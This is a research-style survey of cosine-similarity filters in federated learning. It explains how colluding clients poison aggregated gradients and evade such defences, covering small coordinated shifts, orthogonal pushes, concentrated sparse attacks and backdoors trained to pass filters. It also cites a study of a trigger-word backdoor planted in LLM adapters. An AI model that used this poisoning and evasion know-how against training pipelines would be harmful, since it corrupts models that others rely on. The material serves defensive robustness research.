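Gaucher and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by assuming that the squared length of the aggregate's error is at most ζ² + α‖G‖². If α is below 1 and the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, gradient descent brings the loss to within ζ² / (μ(1 − α)) of its minimum. The proportional error α slows training, while the fixed error ζ can keep the model from ever reaching the minimum. In their analysis ζ comes from differences between honest clients' data, but the bound holds for an error from any source.

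### The mean is not the true gradient

The filter measures each client's angle from the observed mean, but the guarantee depends on the angle from G. If the mean lies φ degrees from G, a client θ degrees from the mean may be as much as θ + φ degrees from G. A cosine cut-off of zero therefore guarantees nothing about the loss unless the mean points exactly along G.

Honest noise alone turns the mean away from G. With n honest clients, the cosine between the two is √(S / (S + 1/n)). For 50 clients and no attackers:

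| S | Angle between the mean and G | Score that ensures a client is within 90 degrees of G | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8° | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 24° | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 55° | 0.82 | 0.17 |

When S is below about 0.13, a cut-off strict enough to give this guarantee would also exclude the honest clients. The server usually doesn't need the guarantee, because honest clients' deviations point in different directions and mostly cancel, but attackers can point all of theirs the same way so that they add up.

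### A Little Is Enough

The best-known attack of this kind, which Xu and colleagues borrowed for ByzMean, comes from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*. For each parameter j, with honest mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, every attacker sends

μ_j − z σ_j

The sign can also be a plus. With IID data, the attackers can estimate both quantities from the clients they control, without seeing anyone else's update.

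Baruch and colleagues chose z to defeat rules that take a median or discard extreme values. The attackers' value becomes the median if enough honest clients hold even more extreme values. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, two such honest clients are enough, because together with the attackers they form a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues therefore set z to 1.75, the point beyond which 2/50, or 4%, of a normal distribution lies. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) divide by the 26 honest clients instead of all 50, which gives 1.43. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, their method gives about 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Xu and colleagues used.

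To see how large a shift does harm, Baruch and colleagues first applied it to every client, with no defence. The best accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Shift in standard deviations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

In the next experiment, only some of the 51 clients attacked. On CIFAR-10, with 20% attackers and z = 1, accuracy fell by 28% of its normal value under the plain average, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. The plain average did best because it diluted the shift. When 24% of clients shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum picks a single client's vector, so it can adopt the whole shift.

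A cosine filter that accepts every client would dilute the attack in the same way. One that drops honest clients while keeping the attackers strengthens the attack by raising the attackers' share of the accepted gradients. Baruch and colleagues calculate that Bulyan's selection step can raise that share from 24% of all clients to 48% of those selected.

Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to flipped signs. A parameter's standard deviation across clients is often larger than its mean, so a small z turns many positive entries negative. Under a plain average with 10 attackers among 50 clients, z has to be five times as large to flip the same entry in the average. But flipped signs don't by themselves make the loss rise. The shift also makes negative entries more negative, and if it is at right angles to G, the inner product in the smoothness inequality doesn't change. Much of the damage must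 then come from repeating the shift over many rounds.

### Outscoring honest clients

Xu and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, if the data are IID and z is small enough, the attackers' vector can be closer to the average gradient than some honest gradient is, and can also have a higher cosine similarity with that average.

If z is below 1, at least one honest gradient is farther from the honest mean than the attackers' vector is. The attackers' vector is z times the length of the vector of standard deviations away from that mean, and the square of that length equals the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean, so at least one of them must be at least the full length away.

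For the claim about angles, the published proof also needs the attackers' vector to be longer than some honest gradient. With z = 0.3 this often fails, because the attackers' vector contains so little noise. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, though, as a direct calculation shows. Take S = 1, so that G and a typical honest deviation both have length 1, and suppose the shift is at right angles to G. The cosines with G are

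- attackers: 1 / √(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96
- honest clients: 1 / √(1 + 1) = 0.71

The attackers score higher because they start from an average, which has already removed most of the noise that lowers an honest client's score.

The filter compares each gradient with the observed mean instead of G. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are attackers, and each submits the honest mean shifted by z = 0.3. At S = 1, honest clients score 0.71 and attackers 0.97. At S = 0.01, the scores are 0.18 and 0.76. Any cut-off that removes only low scores would therefore remove honest clients first. At S = 1, a cut-off at the average score, about 0.77, would exclude all 40 honest clients, and the aggregate would shift by the full 0.3 instead of 0.06.

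A check for unusually high scores does better. Ten identical attackers stand out by 0.26 at S = 1, and a rule with ξ = 2 would flag them if the honest scores had a standard deviation below about 0.065. Each attacker can avoid this by adding its own random noise until its vector is as long as an honest one. The independent noise mostly cancels in the mean, but the common shift stays. At S = 1, attackers would then score 0.72 and honest clients 0.71, a gap that ordinary variation could hide if gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions. At S = 0.01, the added noise hides the attackers less well, since they score 0.25 and honest clients 0.16.

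Experiments support the warning about angles only indirectly. Xu and colleagues report that distance and cosine features were unreliable against such attacks and sometimes caused errors in their own defence, SignGuard. Its plain version, which doesn't use cosines, excluded every malicious vector of this kind on CIFAR-10 and kept 95% of the honest gradients. This version can detect the attack from the balance of signs because the shift lowers every entry. If the attackers instead fixed a random sign for the shift in each parameter at the start, the balance would hardly change, and the cosine calculations above would still apply.

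### Reversing the gradient is easier to catch

In Xie and colleagues' own attack, inner product manipulation, the attackers instead send the honest mean multiplied by −ε, to make the aggregate's inner product with the true gradient negative. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both this attack and A Little Is Enough as the honest mean plus a multiple of an attack vector. That vector is the negative standard deviation in A Little Is Enough and the negative mean in inner product manipulation, where a multiple of 1.1 gives ε = 0.1.

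A one-parameter example from Xie and colleagues shows how attackers can defeat a median. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The attackers need honest values on both sides of zero, which becomes more likely as training converges. Krum is instead vulnerable to a small ε, because short, identical reversed vectors lie very close to one another. Xie and colleagues demonstrated both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, including 12 attackers in the median test and 11 in the Krum test.

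A cosine filter easily detects the short version, because each attacker scores exactly −1, however small ε is, as long as the attackers don't reverse the overall mean. Özfatura and colleagues also say that an angle-based defence can easily detect this attack. If the filter did miss it, a small ε would mainly slow training. With 20% attackers and ε = 0.2, the plain average keeps its direction and loses 24% of its length. The long version used against the median is more dangerous, because it can reverse the mean as −5g did earlier.

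### How far sideways can attackers push?

Suppose the honest clients all send the same gradient, and 20% of the clients collude by sending a vector of the same length at 60 degrees to it. In units of that length, the aggregate has

- 0.8 + 0.2 × cos 60° = 0.90 along the honest gradient
- 0.2 × sin 60° = 0.17 sideways

The aggregate therefore points about 11 degrees away from the honest direction. With the best step size, the smoothness inequality still guarantees 96% of the drop in loss that it would guarantee along the honest direction.

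A cut-off of 0.5, which corresponds to 60 degrees, leaves the attackers a little more room than this. The filter measures their angle from the mean, and they are only 49 degrees from it because they have pulled it towards themselves. They could move to about 72 degrees from the honest gradient before scoring below 0.5, and the aggregate would then be 12.5 degrees from that gradient.

Noise gives them much more room, because the filter has to tolerate it in honest clients. If the attackers send G plus a common sideways vector as long as a typical honest deviation, they have the same cosine with G as an honest client does. On average over the noise, the aggregate then leans away from G by an angle whose tangent is

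share of attackers / √S

The next table applies this to 10 attackers among 50 clients. The scores are measured against the observed mean. The attackers don't know G exactly, so they add their push to the honest mean.

| S | Average lean of the aggregate | Guaranteed drop in loss that remains | Honest score | Attackers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4° | 99.6% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 11° | 96% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
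| 0.1 | 32° | 71% | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 63° | 20% | 0.13 | 0.84 |

(The third column leaves out the random noise in the mean, which reduces progress further.)

No cut-off on low scores can prevent this without also excluding honest clients. S and the attackers' share limit the harm, so larger batches or more local steps help more than a stricter cut-off.

A push of about this length is also what two attacks designed against distance-based defences arrive at. In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed Min-Max and Min-Sum. In both, the attackers add a multiple γ of a chosen direction to the honest mean and make γ as large as a limit allows:

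- In Min-Max, the attackers' vector may be no farther from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other.
- In Min-Sum, its summed squared distance to the honest gradients may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest gradient.

If honest noise is isotropic, two honest gradients are √2 deviations apart, and a vector γ deviations from the mean is √(1 + γ²) deviations from a typical honest gradient. Both limits therefore allow γ to be about 1, more than three times the 0.3 that Xu and colleagues used for A Little Is Enough. So a vector that passes a distance test as honest also passes an angle test.

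Xu and colleagues tested both attacks in the same setting as ByzMean, with the negative standard deviation as the direction. The best test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Rule and attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Min-Max | 68.89 | 47.73 | 23.84 | 27.32 |
| Plain average, Min-Sum | 34.46 | 45.12 | 18.17 | 25.24 |
| Multi-Krum, Min-Max | 52.77 | 40.08 | 21.17 | 53.51 |
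| Multi-Krum, Min-Sum | 27.27 | 47.36 | 38.24 | 32.46 |
| SignGuard, Min-Max | 99.18 | 89.48 | 92.56 | 89.23 |
| SignGuard, Min-Sum | 99.15 | 88.51 | 92.47 | 89.27 |

The rows for the plain average indicate what would happen if a cosine filter admitted everyone. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 93% to 24% or less, compared with 56% under A Little Is Enough. The isotropic model predicts pushes of nearly equal length for Min-Max and Min-Sum, so it doesn't explain why their results on MNIST differ by 34 points. Real gradient noise is probably less uniform across directions than the model assumes.

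### Small pushes add up

Özfatura and colleagues tested whether the A Little Is Enough attack gets its strength from repeating the same shift every round. They ran the usual attack against the trimmed mean, then ran it again with the sign of the shift alternating from round to round. The shift was the same size in both versions, but training converged normally when the sign alternated.

They also measured the cosine between one round's usual shift and the next. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, it averaged 0.94 over 6,250 rounds, and 0.995 or more when clients sent momentum instead of plain gradients. The direction is steady partly because standard deviations are never negative, so two vectors of them can't point in very different directions.

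A model with a single parameter x shows how much repetition matters. Let the loss be (h/2)x², where h is the curvature, and let the attackers add a push of 0.1 to the gradient in every round. The model comes to rest where the true gradient balances the push, at a distance of 0.1/h from the minimum:

| Curvature h | Distance from the minimum | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |

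The same push does a hundred times more damage in the flatter direction, where the gradient takes longer to pull the model back. With a learning rate of 0.1 and h = 0.01, the model takes about 1,000 rounds to cover 63% of the distance. If the push changed sign every round, the model would stay within about 0.005 of the minimum. If the sign were random, the model's typical distance from the minimum would be about 0.2.

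A filter that scores each round separately can't distinguish these cases, since the angles in any one round can be the same. A record of past exclusions doesn't help either if the attackers pass the filter every round.

### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

Özfatura and colleagues used this observation to attack centred clipping, a 2021 defence that takes the previous round's aggregate as its reference. The server measures how far each client's vector lies from that reference, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and averages the results. In the version they attacked, clients send momentum, and a setting β determines how much of the old momentum each client keeps. When β = 0, clients send plain gradients.

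Centred clipping works well against attacks that start from the current honest mean. Their vectors are usually far from the previous aggregate, so the server shortens the whole difference, including the malicious part. Özfatura and colleagues noticed that an attacker who knows the learning rate can work out the previous aggregate from the models the server broadcasts and start from there instead. They also noticed that clipping depends only on length, so a short difference passes unchanged whatever its direction.

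Each round, the attackers proceed as follows:

1. They choose a target vector, in the default setting 90% previous aggregate and 10% current honest mean.
2. They take a vector with a 1 in every entry and subtract its projection onto the target, which leaves a vector at right angles to the target.
3. They scale this vector to a length z, set to 1 in the main tests.
4. They add it to the previous aggregate, and every attacker sends the result.

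Step 4 is the "relocation" in the attack's name. A more general version allows the push to be at other angles. Angles of 90, 120 and 135 degrees worked about equally well, and Özfatura and colleagues preferred 90 because it is harder to detect.

Successive pushes line up without further effort from the attacker, because they all derive from the same vector of ones and momentum makes the target change slowly. Momentum usually helps a defence by reducing the noise in which attackers can hide, but here it also keeps the direction of the pushes steady. A successful push also contaminates the next round's reference. The attacker doesn't need to spy on honest clients, since the attack remained effective when the target was the previous aggregate alone.

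To see how visible the attack was by angle, Özfatura and colleagues measured cosine similarity with the previous aggregate on CIFAR-10 with IID data:

| Radius τ | Momentum β | Honest update | Poisoned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

In every setting, the poisoned update had a higher cosine similarity to the reference than the honest one did. A filter that excluded clients with low similarity to the previous aggregate would have removed honest clients instead of attackers. The comparison favours the attackers because they build their update from the reference, whose direction their earlier updates had already changed. The measurements don't show what a filter based on the current round's mean would have done.

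The attack did great damage to the defences it was tested on. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, CIFAR-10, IID data and β = 0.9, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | Centred clipping, τ = 1 | Geometric median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.3 | 61.9 |
| A Little Is Enough | 72.2 | 80.1 | 32.3 | 71.8 |
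| Inner product manipulation | 72.0 | 86.3 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 78.7 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 80.5 |

(The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' vectors.)

The sideways attack was the strongest in three of the four columns, and reversing the gradient was usually the weakest, even though its angle is the most suspicious. Without momentum, and with τ = 0.1, a single sideways attacker among 25 clients reduced accuracy to 56.6%, while every other attack left it near 85% or higher. Clipping to a small radius limits how far each honest client can move the model in a round, so a steady push from one attacker matters relatively more.

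Schroth and colleagues later added an explicit constraint so that the effects of successive rounds accumulate. In their simplified attack, the attackers look for the vector that displaces the aggregate most, among those whose effect has a cosine close to 1 with the previous round's effect. If two successive pushes have the same length p and their directions have cosine c, the squared length of their sum is 2p²(1 + c), which is 4p² when they align, 2p² when they are at right angles and zero when they oppose each other.

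This constrains the angle between the attackers' own successive effects, but not their angle to the server's reference. A cosine filter would add a second constraint, a minimum score. In the isotropic model, that would restrict attackers little, because a steady push equal in length to an honest deviation already scores at least as well as an honest client.

### Backdoors within the same limits

Attackers can also use this leeway to plant a backdoor. In Baruch and colleagues' version, the attackers start from the estimated honest mean and train the model to respond to a trigger. A penalty discourages changes that are large relative to each parameter's standard deviation. After training, the attackers clip each parameter to within z standard deviations of the mean.

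With z = 0.2 and S = 1, the result would be less than 12 degrees from the honest mean, whatever direction the backdoor requires. Honest clients' gradients would be about 45 degrees from that mean.

Baruch and colleagues used that value of z with 12 attackers among 51 clients. The attackers wanted the model to assign any image with a bright square in the corner to class 0. On CIFAR-10, this backdoor worked on 81% of triggered images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum. It worked on only 7% under the plain average, because the honest clients diluted it. On MNIST, it worked on 37% under the plain average. When the attackers raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in training, it worked on every triggered MNIST image under the plain average, while accuracy on ordinary images was 95.6%, compared with 96.1% without an attack.

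## Does one score for the whole model reveal changes to a few parameters?

Usually it doesn't. The longest parts of an update dominate its cosine, so a change to a few parameters barely moves the score. Suppose a client adds to an honest gradient a change at right angles to it and one tenth as long. The cosine between the original and the altered gradient is

1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

Now suppose the whole change lies in one layer, which holds 1% of the gradient's squared length. That layer's part of the gradient is also one tenth as long as the whole, so within the layer the change is as long as the gradient itself. The layer's own cosine is

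0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.71

If an attacker reversed that layer's gradient, the layer's own cosine would be −1, but the cosine for the whole model would still be 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

A drop in the score is visible only if it is large compared with the variation among honest scores. At S = 1, an honest client among 50 scores about 0.71, and the added change lowers that by about 0.004. If gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions, honest scores can vary by 0.03, which hides the drop. A score computed on the changed layer alone would fall by about 0.21.

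### Concentrating an attack on sensitive parameters

Che and colleagues say their first filter can miss backdoors because of dilution. In a large network, a backdoor may need to change only a tiny fraction of the parameters, and the rest of the update can be honest.

Untargeted attacks can use dilution too. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) describes a hybrid sparse attack that builds on A Little Is Enough. The attackers shift most parameters by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, and a small, sensitive subset by 1.5 standard deviations. They choose the subset with a pruning algorithm, which looks for the few connections that matter most to a network's performance. They also include in the subset all biases and batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network.

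Suppose 5 of 25 clients attack, the small multiple is 0.25, and the subset contains 0.5% of the parameters. If all parameters vary equally, the stronger push lengthens the attackers' total shift by only about 8%. At S = 1, their whole-model score stays at about 0.98, compared with 0.72 for honest clients. In practice, the sensitive parameters often vary more than the others, which makes the push longer.

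A separate score for each layer doesn't necessarily expose this attack, because the attackers also pull each layer's mean towards themselves. In a layer where every parameter gets the stronger push, the scores at S = 1 would be:

| Attackers among 25 clients | Honest score in that layer | Attackers' score in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

A lone attacker would stand out, but five colluding attackers would score higher than the honest clients.

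Özfatura and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 5 attackers among 25 clients and IID data. The final accuracies, in per cent, included:

| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Hybrid attack | Hybrid attack, spread more evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89.2 | 55.8 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8 | 72.8 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Centred clipping | 87.4 | 80.7 | 39.6 | 33.9 |
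| GAS with Krum | 87.7 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 59.5 |
| GAS with Bulyan | 87.6 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 52.5 |

The attack worked against Multi-Krum only when it concentrated the large shift on the sensitive parameters. Multi-Krum excluded all the attackers when they shifted every parameter by 1.5 standard deviations, and accuracy was 87.4%. Accuracy fell to 15.5% when they applied the large shift only to the sensitive subset.

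The GAS defence splits each update into pieces, here 1,000, and checks each piece for outliers. This helped a great deal against the first version of the hybrid attack, which put much of its strong push into the network's final layer. In the version in the last column, the attackers limited the share of that layer they could target, and GAS lost 15 to 22 points. Results for GAS with Krum varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Splitting the update therefore makes concentrated attacks harder, but attackers can respond by spreading their push across the pieces. None of the defences tested was a cosine filter, so the experiment supports the argument about dilution only indirectly.

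### Scoring only the last layer

Some filters score just the last layer, where a network turns its internal features into predictions. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last-layer weights of class i is

(p_i − y_i) × a

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to class i, y_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and a is the vector of features entering the layer. Suppose the model gives a photo of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". With the correct label, the factors p_i − y_i are −0.3 for dog and 0.2 for cat. If the attacker relabels the photo as a cat, the factors become 0.7 and −0.8, so the gradient reverses for both classes.

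Che and colleagues use this formula to argue that the signs of a targeted attack are strongest in the last layer. The formula shows that wrong labels affect that layer directly, but it describes a client that trains normally on bad labels. A Byzantine client can send an honest last layer and hide its backdoor in earlier layers, which a last-layer filter doesn't check.

Secure-CHG's last-layer check always drops at least a quarter of the clients that reach it, which means three if all of ten clients pass the sign test. Che and colleagues tested the filters on CIFAR-10 with two of ten clients labelling dogs as cats. Over rounds 21 to 50, the results in per cent were:

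| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on the attacked class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.12 | 19.52 | 60.45 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.82 | 28.03 | 60.45 |
| Secure-CHG's filters alone | 33.06 | 35.79 | 61.29 |

The filters helped, but the attack still succeeded about a third of the time, only slightly less often than under the median. Adding Secure-CHG's loss-based check lowered the attack's success rate to 18.84%.

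In a separate test, malicious clients planted a backdoor triggered by a 3×3-pixel patch. The complete system reduced the backdoor's success rate from 23.43% to 9.38%. The test didn't measure the filters alone, so it doesn't show how much the last-layer check contributed.

Che and colleagues expect this check to fail near convergence because a weak trigger signal can't be distinguished from the variation between honest clients. Shrinking gradients alone wouldn't make the check fail, and the same is true of whole-model scores.

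### Why CosDefense excludes high scores

CosDefense, the method in *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, compares the last layer of each client's update with the last layer of the current global model. The server takes the absolute value of each cosine, rescales these scores from 0 to 1, and excludes every client whose score is at or above the mean. The rescaling doesn't affect who is excluded, because the mean is rescaled too. Like the average-score cut-off that Lesaignoux and colleagues offer, this rule excludes some clients even when all are honest.

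The filter uses the last layer because that layer differed most between ten models trained separately on MNIST, each on a different mix of digits. It treats high similarity to the model's weights as suspicious because honest updates should keep turning the model in new directions, while the attackers' updates lined up with the existing weights.

The attackers' high scores may have another explanation. In the tested attack, inner product manipulation, malicious clients send a negative multiple of the honest mean. Averaging reduces noise, so any part of the honest updates that consistently lies along the model's weights stands out more in the mean than in a single update. With seven honest clients and S = 0.1, the mean's cosine with the weights would be about twice that of a single update. CosDefense takes the absolute value of the cosine, so reversing the mean doesn't lower the score. If so,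 CosDefense is detecting that the attackers' updates have less noise, and attackers could avoid detection by adding noise.

In the experiments, the server chose 10 of 100 clients each round, and the 30% that were malicious began attacking at round 200. After 1,000 rounds, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Krum | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
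| Clipping, then median | 19.29 | 21.24 | 20.89 |
| CosDefense | 83.37 | 67.63 | 52.02 |

This is a large advantage against one untargeted attack. Although the paper presents CosDefense as a defence against backdoors, it didn't test any.

### A separate cosine for each layer

Checking every layer avoids having to guess where the attacker will hide. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, build this into existing rules such as Krum and Bulyan. Their method, Layerwise Cosine Aggregation, works as follows:

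1. The server shortens any update longer than the median length to that length.
2. It splits the updates into layers.
3. It runs the existing rule separately on each layer, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) instead of ordinary distance.
4. It joins the results into one update.

With Krum, the final update may therefore combine one client's first layer with another client's second layer.

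Proposition 1 in the paper states that if a rule is Byzantine-resilient, it stays so when the server applies it layer by layer. Resilience here means that, for the true gradient g and some angle α,

(expected aggregate) · g ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖²

together with a limit on how widely the aggregate can vary. The proof works because an inner product over the whole model is the sum of the inner products over its layers. If every layer meets the condition, their sum does too, with α set by the worst layer. The result assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the original rule's limit on the number of attackers holds.

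García-Márquez and colleagues add that splitting the model into layers can improve the guarantee, since Krum's sin α grows with the square root of the number of parameters and each layer has fewer. However, sin α also grows as the gradient gets shorter, and each layer's gradient is shorter than the full model's. A layer with 1% of the parameters and 1% of the gradient's squared length has the same bound as the full model. If noise is equal in every parameter, the worst layer's bound can't be better than the full model's. Adding up the layers' separate bounds, instead of using the worst one for all of them, gives a guarantee at least as good as the full model's.

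The switch to cosine distance has a weaker justification. Cosine and ordinary distance rank neighbours identically when all the vectors have equal length, but clipping at the median shortens only the longer updates and leaves the shorter ones unchanged. Even if the full updates had equal lengths, their individual layers generally wouldn't. The two distances can therefore choose different clients, so the proof for ordinary distance doesn't automatically apply to cosine distance.

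The reported gain of up to 16% comes from Krum on CelebA-S, a task of deciding whether a celebrity is smiling, with each celebrity's photos on a separate client. Average accuracies near the end of training, in per cent, show which change helped:

| Task and rule | Attack | Original | Layers only | Cosine and clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-S, Krum | None | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
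| CelebA-S, Krum | Random labels | 72.3 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | None | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | Random labels | 83.6 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Bulyan | None | 82.8 | 82.8 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

The 16-point gain appeared without any attacker, and most of it came from cosine distance with clipping. The clients also held non-IID data, which the proposition doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, splitting by layer helped Krum but not Bulyan.

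The label attack hardly affected even the original rules, so the experiments mainly show that the new versions make better use of honest updates. García-Márquez and colleagues didn't test a backdoor, a sparse attack or an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### The cost of more tests

Suppose a server excludes a client if any of 20 layers scores too low, and each layer's test wrongly flags an honest client 1% of the time. If the tests are independent, the server excludes about 18% of honest clients in every round. Reducing this to 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per layer. With normally distributed scores, that moves the cut-off from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, so a poisoned gradient can score lower in every layer without being excluded.

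Cosine similarity scores are also noisier for small layers. In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, the last layer has about 5,000 of the model's 11 million parameters. If noise is isotropic, that layer's cosine varies by chance more than 40 times as much as the whole model's.

Applying Krum to each layer separately avoids accumulating exclusions across layers, but gives attackers more chances to be selected. If Krum had a 5% chance of choosing an attacker in each of 20 layers, and the choices were independent, it would choose an attacker in at least one layer 64% of the time.

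*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports a high rate of false alarms in a test on language models. Each of 16 participants trained an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a fixed model, and exchanged it with three neighbours. One participant planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. One of the defences tested was a version of AlignIns, which checks how well an adapter's signs and direction agree with those of the others. It rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters and still missed between 3% and 25% of the attacker's.

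Much of this happened because each participant had to reject one adapter per round. Twelve of the 15 honest participants had no attacker among their neighbours, so they had to reject an honest adapter. These rejections alone made up 29% of the honest adapters received.

### Training a backdoor to pass the filter

An attacker who knows the filter can include its score in the training objective. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MUDGUARD*, designed such an attack against their own defence. Each malicious client computes one update from clean data and another from data with the trigger. It then adjusts the second to minimise

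λ × (loss on the backdoor task) + (1 − λ) × (cosine distance between the two updates)

The distance is an "adjusted" cosine distance, which subtracts each update's mean before comparing the updates. A smaller λ makes the poisoned update harder to detect but weakens the backdoor.

The attacker could add a similar penalty for every layer, but layer tests would still limit how far it could concentrate its changes. A whole-model filter might accept a change that is perpendicular to the full gradient and equal to it in length. The attacker could then put all of that change into a layer with 1% of the gradient's squared length, making the change ten times as long as that layer's own gradient. A layer test with the same cut-off would accept a perpendicular change only up to the length of the layer's gradient. But the attacker could make a change of that relative size in every layer at once, for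 the same total length as before.

The adaptive attack largely failed against MUDGUARD, which groups clients by their patterns of similarity to the other clients and trains a separate model for each group. On MNIST, with 60 of 100 clients malicious and λ = 0.5, the backdoor in the honest group's model worked on only 0.2% of triggered images. In the other MNIST settings, it worked on at most 1.7%.

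FLAME, which clusters updates directly by cosine similarity, separated the clients poorly under the same attack. Its true-positive and true-negative rates were 59% and 57% on MNIST, compared with 97% and 94% for MUDGUARD. FLAME assumes an honest majority, so a test with 60% attackers puts it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues compared whole updates, so their results don't show how well the attack would work against a filter that scores each layer.

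## What happens when honest clients hold different data?

A cosine filter can exclude honest clients even when nobody is attacking. Suppose 50 honest clients train a model with two parameters. Forty hold common data and send the gradient (1, 0). The other ten hold rarer data and send (−0.2, 0.98), which has almost the same length but points about 102 degrees away. The mean of all 50 gradients is (0.76, 0.196). The majority's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to this mean, and the minority's has 0.05.

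A cut-off of 0.1 removes every client with the rarer data, as do a cut-off at the average score (0.78 here) and Adaptive Federated Averaging, whose first cut-off would be 0.23. A cut-off at zero keeps these ten clients, but they score only slightly above it. If only eight of the 50 clients held the rarer data, those eight would score below zero.

A client with rare data can score low in every round, whereas random variation among clients with the same data affects different clients in different rounds.

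### What the exclusion costs

Without the ten clients, the aggregate is (1, 0), which is 14 degrees from the honest mean. By the smoothness inequality, the guaranteed drop in average loss from a step along this aggregate is still 94% of the guaranteed drop from a step along the honest mean.

The filter mostly harms the clients it excludes. Their gradient has an inner product of 0.04 with the honest mean, so a short enough step using that mean would have lowered their loss slightly. Its inner product with (1, 0) is −0.2, so the filtered step raises their loss. An operator who watches only average accuracy could easily miss this harm.

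Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same kind of failure in rules that don't use cosines. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers. Each digit had fewer examples than the one before, and the clients held different digits. The plain average reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. Karimireddy and colleagues report that Krum and the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have been imbalanced too, because a model that knows only three of ten equally common digits can't get 80% right.

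Larger batches don't solve this problem, because they don't average out the differences between clients' data.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used real medical data to compare runs in which one hospital attacked with runs in which the same hospital was absent. Under aggregation rules that ignore how much data each hospital holds, losing the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points on heart-disease records from four hospitals and by 7.5 to 10.4 points on skin-lesion images from six centres. The attack itself lowered accuracy by only a further 2.3 to 3.8 points on the skin images and changed it by at most 2.6 points on the heart records. A filter that wrongly excluded the largest hospital in every round could therefore do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop.

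Larger clients can also have unusual updates. On the heart records, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to the smallest hospital, which held 6% of the data. On the skin images and a set of breast-cancer records, these methods tended to discount larger institutions. Malkani didn't test a cosine filter, but such a filter also penalises updates that differ from the rest.

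If the server weights the mean by the amount of data, as Adaptive Federated Averaging does, small clients are also at a disadvantage because they contribute less to the mean. In the skin-lesion data, the largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest 1.9%. If all six centres sent updates of equal length at right angles to one another, the largest would score 0.91 and the smallest 0.03, even though no update would be more unusual than the others.

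### Why convergence makes this worse

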